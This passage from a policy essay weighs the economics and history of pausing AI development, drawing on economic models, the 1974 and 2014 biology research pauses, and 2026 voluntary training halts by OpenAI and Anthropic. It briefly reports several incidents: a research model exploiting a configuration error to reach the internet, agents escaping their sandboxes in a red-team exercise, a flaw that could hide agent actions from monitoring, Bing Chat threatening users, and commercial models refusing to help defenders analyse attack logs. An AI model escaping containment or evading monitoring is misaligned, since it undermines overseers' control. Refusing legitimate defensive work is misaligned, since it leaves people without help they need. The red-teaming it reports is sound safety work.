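Someone with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for enormous wealth, while someone with γ = 2 would stop using the AI within five years. The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. A difference of one percentage point in annual risk can therefore change the answer from 40 years of AI to none, and nobody can measure that risk nearly that precisely.

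Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Even cautious people would accept much more risk for this, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In a crude example, someone who expects to live another 40 years would break even on a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of immediate death and a 50 per cent chance of living another 80 equally good years.

The simple version can be used to work out when to stop, but not whether to pause and resume. In it, the annual risk stays at 1 per cent however long society waits, so waiting has no benefit. A supporter of a temporary pause has to believe that the risk would fall during the pause.

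### Acemoglu and Lensman: waiting to find out

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), give a reason to wait, which is that people learn over time whether a technology is dangerous. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but might be capable of causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the new technology is dangerous.

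How quickly people should become reassured about a technology depends on how likely it would be to cause a visible disaster if it were dangerous. Suppose they initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If a dangerous technology would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster each year, five years without one should lower their estimate to 4 per cent. With a 3 per cent annual chance, the same five years should lower it only to about 18 per cent.

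In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. Companies left alone adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax helps but is generally not enough, since the danger differs between industries. They also find that when damages are large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can justify slower adoption. An industry that can't return to its old technology would suffer damage that keeps growing. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the present value of permanent damage is about 33 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2 per cent a year, and 100 times if it grows by 4 per cent.

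These results concern the use of a technology, so they support limits on AI in dangerous industries more directly than they support a halt to training. They also depend on people continuing to learn about the dangers during the delay. If people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using new models, a pause in training would delay that learning as well as the harm.

### Bostrom: the cost of dying while you wait

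In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since these people will all die otherwise. If they have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to about 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

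A comparison between launching now and never launching leaves out the harder question of whether to launch later, when the danger may be lower. In a rough calculation, much simpler than Bostrom's own, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.8 per cent, the share of the world's people who die each year.

| Chance of catastrophe now | Reduction in that chance from a year's safety work | Chance of a safe launch | Proportional gain | Wait a year? |
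|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | 95% to 95.5% | 0.5% | No |
| 20% | A hundredth | 80% to 80.2% | 0.25% | No |
| 20% | A tenth | 80% to 82% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 50% | A hundredth | 50% to 50.5% | 1% | Yes, narrowly |

If the risk is 20 per cent, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on whether safety research removes a tenth of that risk in a year or a hundredth. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest once developers have a nearly finished system to study. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. This supports having the ability to stop later, which the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for, and weighs against pausing too early. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

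Whether a pause is worth the delay depends heavily on whether future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. People who agree about every technical fact can therefore still disagree about a pause if only some of them count future generations.

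### When biologists stopped

Biologists have paused dangerous research at least twice. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They asked only for caution in putting other animal genes into bacteria.

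According to Berg, researchers everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, while keeping a few experiments off limits. The riskiest permitted work required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued similar rules in June 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

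The pause probably prevented little harm, since the feared accidents turned out to be unlikely. It also seems to have done little to slow research. Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, three years after Asilomar. But the rules influenced who succeeded. Stephen Hall's history *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how a Harvard team took its human insulin experiment to a military laboratory in England to meet the safety requirements. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by making the gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells. AI developers could respond in similar ways, by moving a training run abroad or designing one to fall outside the legal definition.

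Berg's pause was voluntary, but the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a ban in July 1976. It stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the halt. A board of residents studied the question and recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions, and the council allowed it on those terms in February 1977. The ban lasted about seven months and led to rules that both sides could accept. It covered two universities in one city, so competitors elsewhere could continue.

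The US government began the second big pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 20 NIH projects, and roughly half later received exemptions, including work on animals for testing MERS treatments. The pause did not cover research funded privately or by other governments.

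During the pause, officials commissioned a long study of risks and benefits. In May 2016 a federal advisory board concluded that only a small share of these experiments posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years, and began reviewing the most dangerous proposals individually. People still disagreed about what the reviews should cover. Critics complained that very few projects ever reached the reviewers, and in May 2025 the White House ordered another funding pause.

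The analogy with AI is weakest on commercial incentives and funding. In 1974 few of the scientists had a product to sell, and in 2014 the government could stop work by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers have customers, investors and rivals, and mostly don't need public money. They could also accumulate computing power during a pause and then make up much of the lost work quickly, which a virus laboratory can't do. On the other hand, large training runs depend on a few chip suppliers, which gives governments a means of control they lacked in biology.

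### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had already halted part of its training in August after the Hugging Face attack. The September halt lasted 11 days, and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

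During those days OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and tightened its network restrictions. This is good evidence that a short halt can be useful when the problem is specific and engineers can test the repair, but much weaker evidence that one can help with problems that have no clear test, such as whether a model has the aims its developers intended.

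Outsiders have confirmed only part of the work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. OpenAI could have run the same tests without halting, but the halt ensured that no frontier model could escape through those holes while engineers were closing them.

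Anthropic's pause is longer and less complete. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The delay could last longer if he is not satisfied with progress by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 others are to follow, and that sensitive models now train on isolated clusters. The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but that number means little unless we know how serious they were and how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

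Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admits will offset some of the delay, and Anthropic kept selling its models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic has since held back general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better. Nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is. Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, takes this as a sign that the delay is real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

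Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei published his essay. The rise is almost useless as evidence of what the delay cost, because investors could have read about the delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier, and funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares by the end of that day.

Anthropic's delay did not lead Google to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though it must have begun developing them before it could have known about the delay, so the releases don't show that it took advantage of it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart. OpenAI likewise says that its September halt came at "a real competitive cost", and complains that it did not know whether other developers were working to similar standards.

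These voluntary halts are poor guides to the effects of a mandated one. A company can choose a moment when stopping does it little harm, continue the work it values most, and restart when it likes. The companies that volunteer are also likely to be those with the most to repair or the most interest in safety, so their results may not apply to a developer that a government forces to stop. Such a developer might do the minimum, move staff to work the rules don't cover, and stockpile chips. However, a company should lose less ground under a law that also binds its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI would avoid much of the loss they say they suffered by stopping alone if Google had to stop too, unless developers outside the law's reach caught up.

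## Deciding before the evidence is in

All the evidence on a mandated pause is indirect, and officials often have to decide on smaller interventions with evidence that is nearly as weak. The US government ordered Fable 5 offline within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak, when the model had been public for three days. If officials wait for better evidence, any harm continues in the meantime.

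### How much proof should come first?

In 2024, Californians argued about whether to act before the evidence was in as they debated SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy also doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

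Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and warned that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard favours inaction because the available evidence is skewed. Companies know most about their own systems' failures and choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than diffuse ones, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until one happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it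 exploded in 1986. Even if each launch had a one-in-four chance of being fatal, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in 13.

Some evidence will never exist unless a law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email in court. They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 ways for governments to gather evidence, such as registering frontier models and requiring developers to monitor them after release.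 As of February 2025, Britain and Canada had adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute. Some US states have since enacted others.

Process rules also impose burdens, which should be weighed against the harm each rule would help prevent. A registration scheme, for example, prevents no harm if nobody uses it to make a decision. Casper and colleagues call the harm from unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but they compare it with the large-scale risks of AI as a whole, not just the harm a particular rule would help prevent.

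The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The 2024 article also favours transparency requirements, incident reports and perhaps a register of capable models. The remaining dispute is mostly about blocks, withdrawals and pauses. For these, Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches possible events, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to responses agreed in advance. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is could still agree on what to do if a model passed a particular test. Casper and colleagues object that the steps towards this blueprint are too vague for anyone to tell when they are complete. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting after the Fable 5 order could become a small part of such a blueprint if officials attached a response to each score.

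The later California report by Bommasani and colleagues gives another reason not to wait for observed harm, which is that problems may become harder to fix. The internet's first designers built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers had pointed out its weaknesses long before 1988, when a graduate student's program got out of his control and spread to 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. By the time businesses depended on the internet, its insecure foundations were very hard to replace. But people remember the warnings that came true, and not all do. The fears that led the biologists to pause their work in 1974 turned out to be exaggerated.

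### The break-even rule

None of this tells an official how likely a harm has to be before an intervention is worthwhile. A simple calculation can. Let p be the chance of the harm if nobody acts, H its size, r the share of it that the action would prevent, and C the action's full cost, including any new harms. Without the action, the expected harm is p × H. With it, the expected harm falls to p × (1 − r) × H, but society also pays C. Acting is better if

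p × (1 − r) × H + C < p × H

which simplifies to

p × r × H > C

The break-even probability is therefore C / (r × H). Suppose an order costs 1 and the feared harm is 100, in any unit:

| Share of the harm prevented (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |

If attackers can easily switch to substitutes, so that the order prevents 5 per cent of the harm instead of 50, the harm has to be ten times as likely to justify the order. If the order prevents only 1 per cent, its benefits just equal its drawbacks when the harm is certain. This is why so much of the argument about Fable 5 was about whether other models could match it.

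The rule can settle some disputes without an exact value for p. If experts' estimates run from 5 to 30 per cent, an order with a break-even probability of 2 per cent passes on all of them. An order with a break-even probability of 20 per cent passes only on estimates above 20 per cent, so the experts' disagreement matters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to check the estimates against. Their objection undermines claims that the probability is below the threshold as much as claims that it is above.

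The same rule can show how effective an action needs to be. According to the California report, the British government's Stern Review estimated that unchecked climate change could cost at least 5 per cent of GDP a year, and that reducing emissions would cost about 1 per cent. On those figures, reducing emissions is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the loss. Nobody has an estimate as good as this for the most serious harms from AI.

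Anyone weighing a temporary shutdown can easily use the risk for the wrong period. A harm with a 10 per cent chance of happening in a year has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in any eighteen days. Comparing the annual figure with the cost of an eighteen-day shutdown makes the shutdown look nearly 20 times as valuable as it is.

The rule also compares an action only with doing nothing. Suppose a narrower order would cost 0.2 and prevent 40 per cent of the harm, while the full order would cost 1 and prevent 50 per cent. The full order costs another 0.8 to prevent another 10 per cent of the harm, so it is the better choice only if the chance of the harm is above 8 per cent. At 3 per cent, the full order is better than doing nothing and so passes the break-even test, but its net benefit is only half that of the narrower order.

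### What the rule leaves out

Total costs and benefits don't show who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. The US budget office OMB (2023), in a marked-up draft of its guidance on regulatory analysis, describes the option with the largest net benefits as the most efficient "ignoring distributional effects". A government could give more weight to losses among the poor. If the order's costs fell entirely on people whose losses counted double, C would rise from 1 to 2 and the break-even probability from 2 to 4 per cent. Economists disagree about whether to use such weights. Viscusi, who reviewed the draft, urged OMB to abandon them.

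He also wanted a higher discount rate than the 1.7 per cent that OMB proposed. For an order that costs 1 and prevents half of a harm of 100 thirty years from now, raising the rate from 1.7 to 3 per cent increases the break-even probability from 3.3 to 4.9 per cent. Other disagreements, such as whether data protection can be weighed against working hours at all, are harder to quantify.

The rule becomes unhelpful when H is enormous. If the feared harm is a million instead of 100, an order that prevents half of it breaks even at a probability of 0.0002 per cent, so almost any fear would justify it. But the same arithmetic applies to dangers the order creates. If a pause slightly raised the chance that a less careful developer would cause the same disaster, that increase could outweigh all the pause's other effects.

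Irreversible harm also needs separate treatment. The rule treats the decision as a one-time choice, but governments can often act now and reconsider later, unless the first decision has already had effects they cannot undo.

### Who finds a substitute first?

A single value of r also fails to show that a restriction can delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, though a government restricting access faces much the same question. The paper considers three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can steal the model, copy it or build a substitute; casual attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, who use AI to protect software, many of whom have few resources. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing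 it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none.

While access is restricted, each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, at a rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, so the capability it adds for a group at time t is

q × e^(−λt)

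where q is how useful the model is to that group. In the paper's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, the attackers have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore adds more for the defenders.

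The main result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access over time than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. If defenders find them faster, defenders get more access. When λ, the rate of finding substitutes, is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders after a year.

The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes for the model, the better publication looks, but it never becomes the better choice if its other drawbacks are large enough. Casual attackers might never have found a substitute, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Commey also counts against publication the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

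A head start for defenders, such as the one Anthropic gave companies through Project Glasswing, works only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute. If repairs take two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one succeeds hardly more often. At the baseline rates, where repairs take about five months and attackers need 13, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Once the head start is reasonably long, helping defenders work faster improves their chances more than extending it does.

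Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a head start in 31 per cent, keeping the model on the developer's servers in 18 per cent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7 per cent. These are shares of the combinations tried, not the probability that each policy is right. Keeping control of the model came out best in 8 per cent of combinations when Commey used narrow ranges for the assumptions and in 32 per cent when the ranges were wide.

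The paper is therefore more useful as a list of things to measure than as advice on what to do. Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find substitutes, or how many casual attackers publication would create. The paper's model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, although one new open-weight AI model could supply both on the same day. It combines sudden withdrawal and political interference with other harms of control, and the baseline sets the one-off losses from them at zero, which is a serious gap for anyone applying it to the Fable 5 order.

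Safeguards have hindered defenders in at least one real case. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Nobody measured how long the refusals delayed them.

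### Waiting, testing and keeping options open

Information has value when it could change a decision. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that an AI system is dangerous, in which case it will do 100 units of harm, spread evenly over five months. An order would prevent half the harm and cost 0.2 a month. A free and perfectly accurate test will show after one month whether the system is dangerous. The government has four options:

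| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Impose the order for all five months | 0.50 |
| Wait for the test, then act if the system is dangerous | 1.18 |
| Impose the order for one month, then continue only if the system is dangerous | 1.28 |

The five-month order meets the break-even condition, but it is much worse than either option that uses the test, because it restricts a harmless system in 97 per cent of cases. The one-month order is slightly better than waiting because it protects people while the test runs. If it caused a loss of 0.4 for that month instead of 0.2, waiting would be better. The test would not help with the decision if its result could never move the estimate across the break-even point.

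This is why a temporary order differs from the publication of a model's weights. A government can lift an order, but nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 1 if a model is safe and a harm of 5 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it seems worthwhile. But if a year's testing would reveal the danger and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about twice as much.

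The case for waiting is weaker if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. If the developer could switch off a dangerous model after only 0.5 of harm, and users would benefit just as much, releasing the model immediately would be worth 0.85. Fable 5 was this kind of release. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own service for eleven days before it published the weights, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. Such a delay helps only if the developer is willing to change its plans based on what it learns.

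An order can also do permanent damage. A patient who dies during a delay does not benefit when the government ends it, and a foreign customer who has moved to another supplier may not come back. Even if the US repealed its chip rules tomorrow, Chinese companies would keep the factories and skills they built in response.

### Temporary orders that last

The best argument against "act now and reconsider later" is that governments may not reconsider. An official who lifts an order will get the blame if a disaster follows, while few people will notice the benefits lost if the order stays. Companies that have paid to comply may also want to keep a rule that burdens new competitors.

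The calculation should include this risk. In the example above, the one-month order is better than waiting by 0.1. But if the test finds the system harmless and the government keeps the order anyway, the other four months add a loss of 0.8 and prevent no harm. A 13 per cent chance of this is enough to cancel the advantage of acting early.

Pauses have varied widely in length. Italy restored access to ChatGPT after four weeks, and the United States lifted its controls on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but the US funding pause on dangerous virus research lasted three years. A long pause isn't necessarily a mistake, since the danger may last just as long, but estimates of the harm from a pause should allow for it running past its planned end.

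### Making an intervention easier to judge

Dudley (2025), commenting on the US guidance for regulatory analysis, asked for more advice on designing rules so that governments can learn from them and evaluate them later. Several of the AI interventions since 2023 would have been much easier to judge if officials had planned for evaluation at the start.

A regulator should state what it wants to achieve and how it will measure success. The Garante did part of this in 2023, when it gave OpenAI a list of specific changes with deadlines. Outsiders could then check whether OpenAI had complied, but not whether Italians were better off. The Garante could also have required OpenAI to report how many people asked it to correct false statements and how many succeeded. The US aim of keeping as large a lead as possible over China has no comparable measure of success.

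The measure is of little use without figures from before the intervention. A private company happened to have counts of Grok's images from the nine days before the surge. Regulators can also stop evidence from disappearing, as the European Commission did when it ordered X to keep its internal documents. The Commerce Department could have asked Anthropic on 12 June to preserve its records of how people had used Fable 5.

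When a rule starts at different times for different groups, researchers can compare the groups, as they will be able to do with the EU's two starting dates for high-risk AI. If regulators instead drew lots to decide which of a set of similar companies had to comply first, the groups would differ only by chance. But the second group's customers would have to wait for protection, which is hard to defend in an emergency.

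When a rule has an expiry date, officials have to decide again whether to keep it. The 1976 ban on some DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was first set to last three months. It lasted longer, but only because the council voted to continue it. The California report describes a gentler approach in pesticide regulation, where officials can register a product conditionally and re-evaluate it as the science changes.

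When officials publish their reasons, other people can check them against what happens later. The Garante published the legal grounds for its orders, whereas the US government has never published its evidence against Fable 5. Some of that evidence may need to stay secret, but officials could write down their reasons at the time and give them to an independent inspector. Commey suggests that a developer deciding how to release a model should also record what would make it reconsider, such as a new foreign open-weight model or a failure to deploy promised repairs. A government could do the same. If the Commerce Department had listed on 12 June the test results that would persuade it to lift the order, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have judged whether eighteen days was too long.
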